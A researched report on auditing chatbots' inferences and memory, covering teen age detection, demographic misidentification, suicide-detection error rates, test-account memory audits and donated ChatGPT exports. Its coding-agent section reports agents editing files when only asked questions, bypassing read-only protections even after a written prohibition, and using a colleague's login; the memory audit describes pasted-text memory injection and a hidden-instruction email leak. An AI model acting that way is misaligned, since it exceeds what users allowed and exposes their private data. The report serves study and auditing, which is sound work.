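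Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, used test accounts to check whether ChatGPT failed to identify teenagers. Its *ChatGPT for Teens* describes how testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and behaved like young teenagers for seven days, in more than 160 chats. They talked about puberty, locker combinations, middle-school homework and needing a lift from their parents, and told ChatGPT that they were 13. The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an ‘unacceptable risk’ to young users* reports 982 prompts. ChatGPT acknowledged that the user was 13, but no account moved to the teen version.

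This is strong evidence that information in the conversation doesn't reliably reach whatever decides the account's age category. It is weaker evidence about sensitivity, because a handful of week-old accounts is too few to estimate a rate, and the system also uses account age and usage patterns, which may take longer to build up. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that people go into the teen version automatically if the system estimates that they are under 18 "or they state their age is between 13 and 17". The testers stated their age in a chat, not at registration, so OpenAI broke its promise if that promise covers chats. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* had already noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how well it detects teenagers who gave a false age.

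### Which users get misread

An overall error rate can hide large differences between groups of users. Zaman and Garimella (2026), of Rutgers University, found such differences when they tested how much a language model could infer about people from their chatbot histories. For their May 2026 study, *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, they collected the complete ChatGPT histories and self-reported age, gender and country of 1,057 paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They had an open model, Llama-3.3-70B, remove every message in which a user declared a personal detail such as age, gender or family role. The same model then guessed each person's age bracket, gender and country from the user's remaining messages.

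The results are F1 scores, which combine sensitivity and positive predictive value into one number between 0 and 1. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23. A conventional classifier came close to the language model on age, with 0.48, but was far behind on country. For most users, the guesses about gender and country settled within the first 5 per cent of their history, while the guesses about age took much longer.

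The country score may overstate the model's ability, because the paper's list of declarations that the filter looked for doesn't include where people live. According to the introduction, the researchers removed named entities, which would cover place names, but the methods section seems to use that step only for counting disclosures. The model could also identify Brazilians because they wrote in Portuguese. None of this affects the more interesting result about which users the model got wrong.

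| Group | Users | Share the model identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 697 | 89% |
| Women | 360 | 50% |
| India | 456 | 95% |
| Brazil | 205 | 81% |
| Nigeria | 206 | 75% |
| Pakistan | 190 | 53% |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 389 | 69% |
| Aged 45 or over | 59 | 0% |

The model misidentified 165 of the 360 women as men. When it guessed that someone lived in Pakistan, it was right 98 per cent of the time, but it failed to identify nearly half of the people who lived there. An auditor who looked only at positive predictive value would have passed it on Pakistan. The model labelled most of the Nigerians and Pakistanis it missed as American or British. When it named a country outside the four in the study, it chose the United States or the United Kingdom 91 per cent of the time.

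Zaman and Garimella also read 600 of the model's explanations for its guesses and found four stereotypes in them. The model treated technical topics as a sign of being male, technical skill as a sign of living in the West, fluent English as a sign of being American, and current interests as a sign of youth. So it could guess that a woman in Lagos who writes good English and asks about Linux is an American man. Models' explanations don't always reflect what drove their answers, but these are consistent with the pattern of errors in the guesses.

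Because the study used Llama and recruited its volunteers from a crowd-working site, it can't show how ChatGPT models its users. It does show that an audit should report errors separately for each group. If an age classifier relied on current interests in the same way, the adults it sent to the teen version would disproportionately be those with youthful hobbies. OpenAI has published nothing that would let anyone check whether this happens.

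### Detecting suicidal intent

Nearly a dozen US states have recently passed laws that require operators of companion chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and direct users to help such as the 988 crisis line, according to *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, an article Hanson co-wrote for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. Oduro (2026), in *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms*, names California's SB 243 and New York's A6767 as examples. Several of the laws require "evidence-based methods" without defining them. Hanson and the article's other writers say they know of no scalable and highly accurate way to predict a person's intent to harm themselves outside strict clinical settings.

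Most of these laws concern what a user expresses, which annotators can check, at least roughly, by reading the conversation. Oregon's SB 1546 also covers self-harm "intent", which they can't fully determine from the text. People at risk may say very little. In one test that Hanson describes, a chatbot received the message "I wonder about death lately, but not how or when it would happen". It treated this as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources. Users who are not at risk may write alarming things in song lyrics or a novel.

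Stamatis and colleagues have published unusually complete figures from real conversations with Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health support. Its maker, Slingshot AI, employs four of the six authors, so this is the operator's own audit, not a third party's. The researchers drew 600 conversations at random from 20,000, and clinicians who couldn't see the system's results checked them for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The clinicians found such signs in six conversations. The language model that Slingshot uses to screen conversations for its audit had flagged those six and five others.

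| Measure | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 6 of 6 | 100% |
| Specificity | 589 of 594 | 99.2% |
| Positive predictive value | 6 of 11 | 54.5% |

Nearly half of the flags were false, even with a specificity above 99 per cent, because only 1 per cent of the conversations contained what the model was meant to detect. The sensitivity is also very uncertain because there were only six true cases, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 54 to 100 per cent. The clinicians judged only the conversations, so nobody knows how many of the users in those six, or in the other 594, meant to harm themselves.

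A test set can make a classifier look much better than it would be in use. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) reports a sensitivity of 96.7 per cent for suicide, a specificity of 97.8 per cent and a positive predictive value of 87.5 per cent. Judging by the error counts, about one in seven of its test texts concerned suicide. If the filter kept the same sensitivity and specificity in traffic like Ash's, where 1 per cent of texts did, only about 31 per cent of its flags would be right. In a general-purpose chatbot, where most requests have nothing to do with suicide, the share would probably be lower still.

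Whether false flags are acceptable depends on what happens after them. Slingshot's screening model passes its flags to clinicians, so a false one means a few minutes of extra reading, and Stamatis and colleagues deliberately set the model to over-flag. A false flag that sends a message to a teenager's parents could do real damage. Missing a case may be worse than either kind of false flag. Ash's live safety classifier, which is separate from the screening model, missed 80 conversations that clinicians later confirmed as containing suicidal thoughts or self-harm, though the chatbot still gave crisis resources in 77 of them. One Ash user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and levels of risk, and the classifier did not flag later messages written only in that code.

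Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT's teen version on prompts that included 201 that child psychiatrists had decided in advance called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a named professional or a general medical resource. ChatGPT gave one for 74 per cent of these. It also gave one for 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit disorder, none of which needed it. A missing resource doesn't prove that the model failed to detect the risk, since it may have responded to it in some other way. The organisation also did not measure how closely its raters agreed.

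Testers opened more than a dozen new teen accounts, linked each one to a parent's, and talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for five minutes to an hour. No parent account received an alert. OpenAI replied that accounts have to be linked for about three hours before alerts work. Some had been linked for longer, but the report does not give the number.

The state laws alone won't produce these error rates. Most require operators to report how many users they referred to crisis services, and a total of 10,000 referrals could include thousands of false alarms and leave out thousands of people at risk. To interpret the total, a regulator would at least need clinicians to read a random sample of conversations, including ones the system did not flag, as Stamatis and colleagues did. More people would then read very private conversations. Hanson notes that inferring someone's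 mental state already counts as handling health data under laws such as Washington's My Health My Data Act, so an operator may have to make the guess under one law and justify it under another.

### Misreading what the user wants done

Systems also guess what users want from them at a given moment. This matters most for coding agents, AI systems that can read and change a software project by themselves. A developer who asks "why is this slow?" may want an explanation or may want the agent to make the code faster. If the agent guesses wrong, it may rewrite files the developer wanted to leave alone.

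*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, November 2026) tested how often agents go beyond what the user wanted. Lim and Neo took 100 real coding sessions from a public dataset and cut each one off partway through. A language model then played the user, keeping the same tone and project, for up to three more exchanges with the agent under test. Separate automated judges scored only what the agent did after the cut. Lim and Neo did this with three agents (Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro) and three scenarios, for a total of 900 audits.

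The method combines two of the stand-ins from earlier in the section. The start of each session is real, and the researchers know what the user wants after the cut because they wrote the scenario. The real opening also made the tests harder to recognise. A judge that compared transcripts with other real sessions picked the continued sessions as more realistic 42 per cent of the time, the original sessions 43 per cent, and scenarios that a model had written from scratch 29 per cent. Only five of the 900 transcripts contained any hint that the agent suspected a test.

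In one scenario, the simulated user asked only questions and never requested a change. Kimi K3 edited files anyway in 31 of 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. In one of those sessions, Kimi wrote in its reasoning, "This is a question, but it might be inviting a solution", and then edited the file. When asked how feasible something was, DeepSeek built it.

In another scenario, the file the agent needed to change was read-only. The agents got around the protection in 87 to 94 per cent of sessions. That could be disobedience or a reasonable guess that the setting was a mistake, so Lim and Neo ran the sessions again with a written rule that agents must not edit such files or change their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro then stopped doing this completely, which suggests that they had misjudged what the user wanted. Kimi K3 still did it in 13 of 100 sessions,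 and a bad guess doesn't explain those cases because the user's wishes were now in writing.

Serious overreach was rare. The three agents averaged 1.38 to 1.53 on a scale from 1 to 10 across all the scenarios, and about seven in ten sessions scored 1. In the remaining scenario, agents used a colleague's login in only 1 to 6 of 100 sessions, partly because they never came across it in some runs. DeepSeek models also served as the simulated user and the judges, which may have affected DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores.

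The figures for unrequested edits depend heavily on what counts as one. A human annotator checked ten of the question-only sessions without seeing the judge's verdicts and agreed with the judge on seven. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.44. In all three disputed sessions, the agent had changed only comments or documents, which the annotator did not count as overreach. The written criterion counted any edit, and Lim and Neo kept it. If the annotator is right, only about 55 per cent of the sessions the judge flagged in this scenario were real overreach, so the agents misread their users little more than half as often as in the headline figures.

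## What can auditors learn from test accounts?

A *test account* belongs to a user the auditor has invented, so the auditor knows everything that is true of that user. The auditor talks to the chatbot as this user, then checks what the chatbot has kept. This needs only black-box access, so the operator doesn't have to cooperate. Because an account outlasts a single conversation, the auditor can also test what a system remembers between conversations, which Lim and Neo's continued coding sessions could not test.

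### From housing to chatbots

Test accounts adapt a method that economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. Later researchers sent employers matching job applications that differed only in the applicant's name, such as Emily or Lakisha. In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed testing online platforms the same way, with computer programs impersonating users, and called this a "sock puppet audit". One advantage was that an auditor could give an invented user an illness or a sexual orientation that real volunteers might not want to discuss.

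In an early experiment, reported in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2014), Datta, Tschantz and Datta sent one group of simulated browsers to websites about substance abuse while a control group waited. Both groups then collected advertisements on a news site. Only the first group got advertisements for a rehabilitation centre, so the visits had influenced the advertising. But Google's Ad Settings page, where people could look up what Google had inferred about them, was the same for both groups. Datta and colleagues also pointed out that all such experiments can prove that a piece of information has an effect, but not that it has none.

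Many early test accounts followed a fixed script, but newer ones are more lifelike. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,120 accounts on the social network X, each run by a language model. The model read each post and decided, in character as one of 14 invented people, whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. Auditors can use such accounts to compare how a platform treats different users and to find out what a system stores about each of them.

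### How FORGETMENOT worked

In *FORGETMENOT*, Ismat Jarin, Tu Le and Athina Markopoulou used test accounts to audit chatbot memory. In June and July 2026 they tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, a companion chatbot.

The researchers began by inventing two people and giving each of them 83 details in 11 categories, from a passport number to a favourite food. They chose values that a language model would be unlikely to guess, such as random identity numbers or a rare chronic illness for a young adult. Security researchers call planted values like these *canaries*. If a chatbot later produces one, it almost certainly got it from the account and not from general knowledge.

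A language model then wrote both the user's and the chatbot's messages. Each invented person had about 13 conversations of 10 to 14 turns on everyday tasks, such as drafting an email or planning expenses. The person mentioned the details in passing, without asking the chatbot to remember anything. The researchers added typing errors and unfinished sentences to some messages.

In a second version, the user pasted in a text, such as an old email, that contained the details and phrases like "remember this", then asked the chatbot to rewrite or summarise it. A person who does this wants help with the text, but the chatbot may treat the phrase as an instruction. The researchers call this "stealth memory injection".

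They then questioned each chatbot in three conditions: with all memory on, with the chat history deleted but saved memory kept, and with everything deleted. After the full deletion they waited 48 hours. They checked the memory page, asked what the chatbot remembered, and asked about each detail. They also approached the details indirectly, by requesting help with a task that required one, pressing for a quick answer, or describing an urgent situation in which a trustworthy person needed the information.

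The test took 3,804 sessions, 636 to plant the details and 3,168 to look for them. A language model, GPT-4.1, graded the replies. To check the grading, two people independently labelled 500 replies, agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.93), and settled their differences. GPT-4.1 matched their final labels 99 per cent of the time.

The main measure is the leakage rate:

leakage rate = replies that disclose the true detail ÷ all replies evaluated for that detail

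A reply doesn't count as a leak if the chatbot confirms that it has the detail but doesn't give it. A reply that gives a wrong value doesn't count either, so this measure would miss the false belief that Ruth is moving to Leeds.

### What the chatbots kept

The researchers counted a detail as stored if they saw it at least once, either on the memory page or in answer to a direct question. They did this after deleting the chat history and leaving saved memory on. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of details, out of 83, for the ordinary conversations:

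| Chatbot | On the memory page | General question | Specific questions | Found by any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 33 | 26 | 59 | 67 |
| Replika | 32 | 35 | 40 | 49 |
| Copilot | 0 | 15 | 29 | 33 |
| Gemini | 0 | 14 | 25 | 28 |
| Claude | 21 | 5 | 21 | 26 |

The last column gives the 80.7 per cent that ChatGPT stored and the 31.3 per cent that Claude stored.

The paper's abstract gives the gap between visible and stored memory as "around 20%", and its introduction describes visible memory as revealing 20 per cent less than the total stored. Neither wording quite fits the results. The figure is the average gap of 21 percentage points between what specific questions and the memory pages revealed, measured as a share of all 83 details rather than of those the chatbots had stored. Across all five chatbots, the memory pages displayed 86 of the 203 details that the researchers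 found by any method, or about 42 per cent, so they left out more than half of what the chatbots had kept.

No single method found every detail. Claude's memory page and the specific questions each revealed 21 of the 26 details found. ChatGPT revealed 59 details, or 71 per cent, at least once in response to specific questions, but its leakage rate for those questions was only 35 per cent. It may have answered inconsistently or kept some details for only one of the two invented people. In either case, an auditor who asks once about one person will miss many details.

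Indirect questions sometimes drew out information that direct ones didn't. With all memory on, Replika never gave the user's legal name when asked for it directly, but gave it in 75 per cent of replies to two of the indirect approaches. Copilot denied having the user's date of birth but later disclosed it. A chatbot's denial that it has a piece of information is therefore poor evidence that it doesn't have it.

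Pasted text raised the number of stored details from 33 to 54 for Copilot, from 26 to 39 for Claude, from 28 to 37 for Gemini and from 67 to 70 for ChatGPT. The averages imply that Replika's number fell from 49 to 39. Claude stored no identifiers from the ordinary conversations but half of those in the pasted texts, including phone numbers and legal names. The phrases about remembering may not explain all of these changes, because the pasted-text conversations were also much shorter and included the details all at once.

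### What survived deletion

ChatGPT's 26.7 per cent leakage after full deletion means more beside the rate before it. These are the rates for specific questions to the four general-purpose chatbots, first with saved memory on and then with everything deleted:

| Chatbot | Ordinary conversations: before | After | Pasted text: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% | 45.5% | 28.3% |
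| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 1.9% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 7.9% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% | 19.4% | 5.0% |

Deleting Copilot's memory made almost no difference in the ordinary conversations but removed nearly everything after the pasted texts. If Copilot ignored deletion requests, the rates should have stayed high in both cases. The results fit better with a deletion that failed or was slow on some accounts, though with so few accounts this is a guess.

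ChatGPT's result is hard to interpret because the researchers waited only 48 hours, while OpenAI had set itself a 30-day deadline. Asking the same questions again on day 31 would show whether the company had broken its promise. Gemini's "after" figures come from a different procedure than the others, because its option to delete all memories wasn't available to the researchers, who could only delete the chat history.

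Lucky guesses probably don't explain the leaks. Gemini answered none of the specific questions correctly after the ordinary conversations were gone, and it should have got some right if guessing were easy. But a chatbot could guess some details, such as a user's gender or language, and the study had no control group like the one Datta and colleagues used, because every account had received the details.

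The email test covered only Gemini, because the other chatbots didn't send emails by themselves. Its leakage rate was 31.9 per cent, below the 71 per cent of details that got out at least once. Identifiers leaked least, at 10 per cent. The test conditions were worse than everyday use. The accounts had all their memory turned on, and the details had come from pasted text, which made Gemini store more. The researchers also assumed that a hostile or careless prompt had triggered the email, as could happen if someone hid instructions in a message the user opened.

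### What the design leaves open

*FORGETMENOT* is good evidence that these chatbots keep things they don't display and that deletion can fail. It is much weaker evidence about how often this happens to real users, partly because it used only two invented people. When Morosini and colleagues changed the age, gender or location displayed on an X account, the average effect was close to zero, but the changes shifted what particular invented people saw in different directions. An audit with only two invented people could have found an effect in either direction, or none.

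What a chatbot learns also depends on who is talking to it. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models on the same tasks with simulated users of different characters. In health consultations, the models scored 15.93 points higher (out of 100) on obtaining the patient's facts when the user was well-informed and talkative than when the user was private and in a hurry. A chatbot might therefore store a large share of what a talkative user tells it and still know little about a private one.

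All the accounts in *FORGETMENOT* were free ones, and paid versions may remember differently.

The researchers could not look inside the chatbots, so they inferred what each had stored from what it disclosed. A chatbot that refuses to answer looks much like one that has stored nothing. Gemini cited privacy or safety policy in 27.5 per cent of its replies to indirect questions, and Replika in 2.5 per cent, so some of the difference between them may come from refusals. The counts are best read as minimums. Disclosure also can't show where a detail was stored. If ChatGPT repeats something that isn't on its memory page, the detail could be in a hidden store or in a deleted chat that OpenAI's systems haven't finished removing.

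Apart from the email test, the study doesn't cover what the chatbots did with the details. ChatGPT could have used the invented person's bankruptcy to choose an advertisement, and none of the questions would have revealed it.

The biggest gap for an auditor interested in intentions is that the invented users stated their details outright. The researchers' full list had two entries worded as plans, planning a surprise party and planning a crime, but they tested neither. The pasted texts contained only facts about the account holder, so the chatbots could not make the mistake they made with Ruth, who was asking on behalf of her sister.

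An auditor could adapt the design by having the invented user give clues without stating the plan. One account would ask about schools in Leeds and then about removal costs because its owner is moving, and a second would ask the same questions for a sister. A third would ask about neither. In a new conversation, the auditor would then ask all three what the chatbot thinks they are planning. If the first two get the same answer and the third doesn't, the chatbot has drawn an inference from the questions, and that inference is false for one of the two users. "Moving to Leeds" is too common a plan to serve as a canary, so the auditor would need the third account to rule out guessing.

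### Do invented users behave like real ones?

How realistic a test account needs to be depends on the claim. If a chatbot repeats a random passport number after the user has deleted everything, it has kept the number, whether a person or a program typed it. But the finding that ChatGPT stored 80.7 per cent of the details depends on how the invented users talked. They revealed 83 details in about 13 conversations, more than six in each, which is probably far more than most people reveal.

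*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,000 real chatbot conversations with conversations in which language models played users with the same tasks. The real users wrote 150 words per conversation on average, while general-purpose models playing users wrote between 309 and 2,102. These simulated users were also more cheerful, gave more praise, and disclosed more about their relationships, their past and their plans for the future. The extra disclosure matters most here, because a test with such users would make a system look better at learning intentions than it is.

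Simulated users matched real users less closely in what they disclosed when they were given detailed characters. When Liu and colleagues told GPT-5.2 only that it was "a human user", the distance between what it disclosed and what real users disclosed was 58.0, where zero would mean no difference. With a character written to suit the task, the distance rose to 91.5, and the other two general-purpose models showed the same pattern. Auditors of user models need detailed characters, because without them there is nothing about the user to find. A model trained on real users' messages came much closer, at 22.7, though some of the real conversations used for comparison came from its training dataset.

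Real users also give information at a different pace from simulated ones. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), GPT-5 tried to reconstruct the last message a person had sent in each of 998 conversations. A language model judged the real message more typical of a user in 63.2 per cent of cases and the reconstruction in 11.8 per cent. The messages differed most in how they paced information. According to *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), simulated customers volunteer everything relevant at the start and never get really frustrated. Customer-service agents succeeded with 63.6 per cent of real customers, but with up to 77.8 per cent of simulated ones.

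Simulated users may also correct mistakes that real people let pass. Suppose the chatbot tells Ruth, "Since you're moving to Leeds, you'll want to compare mortgages." The chatbot may remove the false note about her move if she objects, but keep it if she ignores the remark. A simulated Ruth who always objected would make the chatbot's memory look more accurate than it would be for real users.

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) provides some evidence for this. It compares real users' replies with simulated ones at the same point in the same conversations. When a chatbot disagreed with something the user had said, real users pushed back 19 per cent of the time if a judge considered the chatbot right and 24 per cent if it considered the chatbot wrong. For a simulator based on GPT-6 Luna, the figures were 21 and 49 per cent. The simulator sometimes corrected the opinion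 it was supposed to hold. In one conversation, a real user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, the chatbot agreed, and the user repeated the argument. In the same position, the simulated user explained why the argument was wrong.

Huang studied users' claims about the world, and people know more about their own plans, so real users might object more often to a wrong guess about themselves. The judge was also a language model from the same family as the simulator. Still, the simulators differed enough that auditors can't assume one is accurate because another is. Real users pushed back more when the chatbot challenged them than when it agreed with them (20.5 against 8.2 per cent), while the Luna simulator pushed back 27.1 per cent of the time in both cases. Claude Opus 5.5's rate did differ between the two cases, but it pushed back about twice as often as real users did.

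A simulated user can keep perfectly to its assigned character and facts and still talk as no real person would. Deng and colleagues had a language model check their simulated users for this kind of consistency, and on average 95.70 per cent of the conversations passed. They say this result doesn't establish that the users behave like people.

An auditor can reduce the problem by starting from real users' messages, as Lim and Neo did, and testing the simulator against real conversations before using it. If neither is possible, the auditor should report what the chatbot kept from these particular conversations and not present the share it kept as typical.

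### Keeping the accounts running

Auditors don't need the operator's permission to use test accounts, but the operator can still make the accounts hard to use. The interfaces that companies offer to programmers don't include long-term memory, so Jarin, Le and Markopoulou had to automate an ordinary web browser. They logged in to each account by hand, solved the puzzles meant to keep bots out, and then let their program take over. On Replika, the program had to type its messages one character at a time.

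The audit was planned for nine products but covered five. Grok's bot detection made automated testing unreliable. Mistral's free version allowed only about 25 messages a day. Meta AI and Perplexity had long-term memory in early 2026 but dropped it during the study. Because of usage limits and other constraints, about 400 hours of testing took two months. These exclusions bias what the public learns, since an operator with good bot detection can avoid an outside audit without intending to.

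Audits can also produce misleading results if a platform detects the test accounts. Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, warn that some systems may recognise invented users and treat them differently. For example, if a chatbot operator quietly limited memory for accounts it suspected were bots, an auditor might report that the chatbot remembered little. The report also warns that most platforms forbid invented users, which exposes outside testers to legal risk.

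Findings can also go out of date quickly. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, repeated earlier tests of how TikTok chooses videos. The work took about nine person-months, partly because TikTok had changed so much that the old methods no longer ran. An earlier audit had found that following an account influenced recommendations most, but more than three years later, watch time had the strongest influence. Mosnar and colleagues also found that using a different measure could produce completely different findings. Chatbot memory is changing at least as fast, so the leakage rates from summer 2026 may already be wrong for some of the five products, and an operator could reasonably say so. Auditors can address this by repeating the audit on a schedule with the same invented users and questions.

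Mosnar and colleagues also used the GDPR to request the data TikTok held on their bots. The bots had liked videos and followed accounts as instructed, but the records suggested that in some tests TikTok's recommender had not taken those actions into account. Without the records, the researchers could have mistaken an action that never registered for one that made no difference. An auditor of chatbots could make the same kind of request for every test account and compare the data with the list of planted details.

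## What can auditors learn from records that users hand over?

Users can ask a company for the records it holds on them, as Mosnar and colleagues did for their TikTok bots. Giving those records to researchers is called *data donation*. Unlike records from test accounts, donated records show what a system kept about people with real jobs, illnesses and plans, and the auditor can ask those people whether the records are right.

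### How a donation works

Article 15 of the GDPR gives users in the EU a legal right to these records. A person can ask whether a company is processing their personal data and, if so, obtain the data and related information, according to the law firm Chrysostomides' *When GDPR Rights Are Used Strategically* (2026). The right covers at least some of what a company infers. Draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the board of EU data protection regulators, listed inferred data among the personal data that a request covers, as Hogan Lovells' *New EU guidance on GDPR right of access open for public consultation* reports. The final version, the EDPB's *Leitlinien 01/2022 zu den Rechten der betroffenen Person*, dates from April 2023. So Ruth could ask to see the inference "Ruth is likely to move" because it is her personal data, while a general pattern such as "people who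 ask about schools often move" is nobody's personal data. Custers and Vrabec think the right applies only partly to inferences.

A company can refuse an abusive request for personal data. In March 2026 the EU Court of Justice held that even a person's first request can be abusive. The case concerned a man who subscribed to an optician's newsletter, asked for his data thirteen days later and then claimed €1,000 in damages. The company has to prove abusive intent, and the exception will probably stay narrow, according to Mondaq's *Abusive DSARs After Brillen Rottler And The EDPB’s VRT/NOYB Decision*. An operator might still object to a thousand identical requests organised by an auditor. But the court distinguished abuse from requests made to learn how a company processes one's data and whether it does so lawfully, which is close to the purpose of an audit.

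ChatGPT users rarely need to cite the law to get their records, because OpenAI offers an export to users everywhere. OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* describes two routes, one through the account settings and one through a privacy portal. The file can take up to seven days to arrive. Business, Enterprise and healthcare accounts have no self-service export, so donated records will mostly come from personal accounts.

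The export contains the user's conversations, with the time of each message. Epoch AI, a research group that runs a tool for analysing these files, also mentions images, audio and billing records, and OpenAI's *Data Export* mentions a list of chats the user has shared by link. Deleted chats are missing. Until recently, the conversations also contained a trace of every saved memory, because ChatGPT saved memories by calling an internal tool named "bio" and the export kept the calls. Two studies used these traces.

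### Who decided what to remember

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the exports of 80 regular ChatGPT users, 27 of them in the United States and most of the others in Germany, Italy, France and Spain. All had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. The researchers found 2,050 saved memories across 65 of the 80 histories, along with the message that had triggered each one, so they could compare what ChatGPT had inferred with what the user had typed.

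Users had explicitly asked ChatGPT to save only 84 of the 2,050 memories, or 4 per cent. It saved the other 96 per cent unasked, which is the figure that *FORGETMENOT* cites. To find the requests, Dash and colleagues searched the messages that triggered the memories for words such as "remember", "store" and "add to memory". This search will miss some requests, because the listed words are all English and 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in other languages. It will also miss requests that use none of the words, such as "from now on, give me metric units".

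The language problem matters little. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) examined 7,051 memories in the donated histories from Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan that Zaman and Garimella had used. They searched for a list of phrases that included Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowed for typing errors, and found a request behind 4.64 per cent of the memories. Neither rule would catch the metric units, but users could have initiated half of the memories only if each rule missed about ten requests for every one it found.

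Users who didn't ask for a memory may still have known about it and been happy with it. ChatGPT can display a notice when it saves a memory, but the notice didn't always appear when Zaman and Hoque tested this on their own accounts.

### Personal details, wishes and plans

Dash and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o, to label the content of each memory. It labelled 28 per cent of them as containing personal data, such as a name or financial details, and 7 per cent as containing data from the categories that the GDPR specially protects, mostly about health.

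GPT-4o's labels are not very reliable. Two of the researchers labelled 100 English memories themselves and agreed with each other 88 per cent of the time, but with GPT-4o only 74 per cent of the time. GPT-4o answered "no personal data" for about 72 per cent of memories, so someone who gave that answer every time would agree with it on that question just as often. The 28 per cent it labelled as personal data is also a poor guide to what the law covers, because the GDPR defines personal data as any information about an identifiable person, and every memory belongs to somebody's account.

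OpenAI stated on its help page at the time that it had trained ChatGPT not to remember sensitive details, such as health, unless the user asked. About 143 of the 2,050 memories (7 per cent) were sensitive, but users had asked for only 84 memories of any kind. If the labels and the keyword rule are right, at least about 59 sensitive memories were saved despite that training. OpenAI's current page warns instead that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it.

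Fifty-two per cent of the memories described a mental state. GPT-4o's labels were more reliable here and matched the researchers' labels 93 per cent of the time on average. Some memories had more than one label, so the shares add up to more than 100 per cent.

| Mental state | Share of the memories that describe one | What one such memory recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Desires | 73% | The user strongly wants to change his life |
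| Intentions | 16% | The user wants to focus on self-regulation |
| Emotions | 14% | The user sometimes feels lonely despite having friends |
| Beliefs | 11% | The user relies on ChatGPT's advice because doctors are hard to reach |
| Knowledge | 7% | The user had not known what a Gantt chart was |
| Perceptions | 7% | The user finds that marijuana slows them down |
| Non-literal language | 2% | The user compares their hair to a basket of bananas |

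Only about 8 per cent of all the memories contained intentions, but 68 per cent of participants had at least one. Intentions are probably more common than this, because GPT-4o was given a narrow definition. A memory had to express a mental commitment, "not just a behavioral plan", and the phrase "plans to" was not enough. Under that rule, "planning a move to Leeds" might not count as an intention, although an auditor of intentions would want to find it and plans are central to Bratman's account of intention. The table's example of an intention, however, reads more like a desire. Anyone with the data could settle this by counting plans separately.

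Many intentions don't last, though Dash and colleagues treat them, like desires, as lasting features of a person. One memory recorded that a user was preparing for a job interview, which presumably took place within weeks. Since the export includes the time of every message, an auditor could count how many plans ChatGPT still listed as upcoming after their date had passed.

### Do the memories match the conversations?

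According to Dash and colleagues, 84 per cent of the memories are directly grounded in what users wrote. The figure is a measure of word overlap. On average, 84 per cent of the words in a memory also appeared in the comparison text, which included the conversation and the user's earlier memories. When the researchers compared each memory only with the message that triggered it, the figure was 47 per cent. Some of the difference arises simply because a longer text contains more words. Including earlier memories also means that a false memory from January can make the same false memory look well grounded in March.

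GPT-4o's ratings are more informative. It judged, on the basis of the same material, whether each memory followed from it:

- 77 per cent restated or paraphrased it
- 14 per cent were logical inferences
- 5 per cent had weak support
- 4 per cent had no support

Roughly 470 of the 2,050 memories went beyond what users had typed. The researchers rated a sample of 50 memories themselves and agreed with the rating model about 94 per cent of the time. Some of the unsupported memories may still be true, because the rating model did not have access to files that users had uploaded. In one case, ChatGPT saved a user's name after the user uploaded a file and asked for a cover letter.

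Other memories go beyond what the user said. One user typed "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." That is a reasonable guess, but the user could have been choosing music for someone else's party. GPT-4o rated the memory as weakly supported. The word-overlap measure would probably rate it highly, since all three words are likely to appear somewhere in a long history. A wrong guess about Nirvana does little harm, but ChatGPT would be making the same leap if it saved "User is moving" after Ruth asked about removal costs.

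Neither measure shows whether a memory is true. If a user lies to ChatGPT, the resulting memory is false but fully grounded in the conversation. Dash and colleagues compared the memories with the conversations but didn't ask the participants whether the memories were true. An auditor collecting donated records could send volunteers their own memories and ask which were true when ChatGPT saved them. That would give the rate of false positives among real users, which test accounts can't provide.

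### Health information in 179,057 conversations

Zaman and Hoque were mainly interested in health. The 1,057 volunteers had uploaded their exports in February 2026, and software had replaced names, places and phone numbers with placeholders. Zaman and Hoque used Llama-3.3-70B, the model that Zaman and Garimella used, to assign the users' side of each conversation to one of seven categories of health information and score the privacy risk from 1 to 5.

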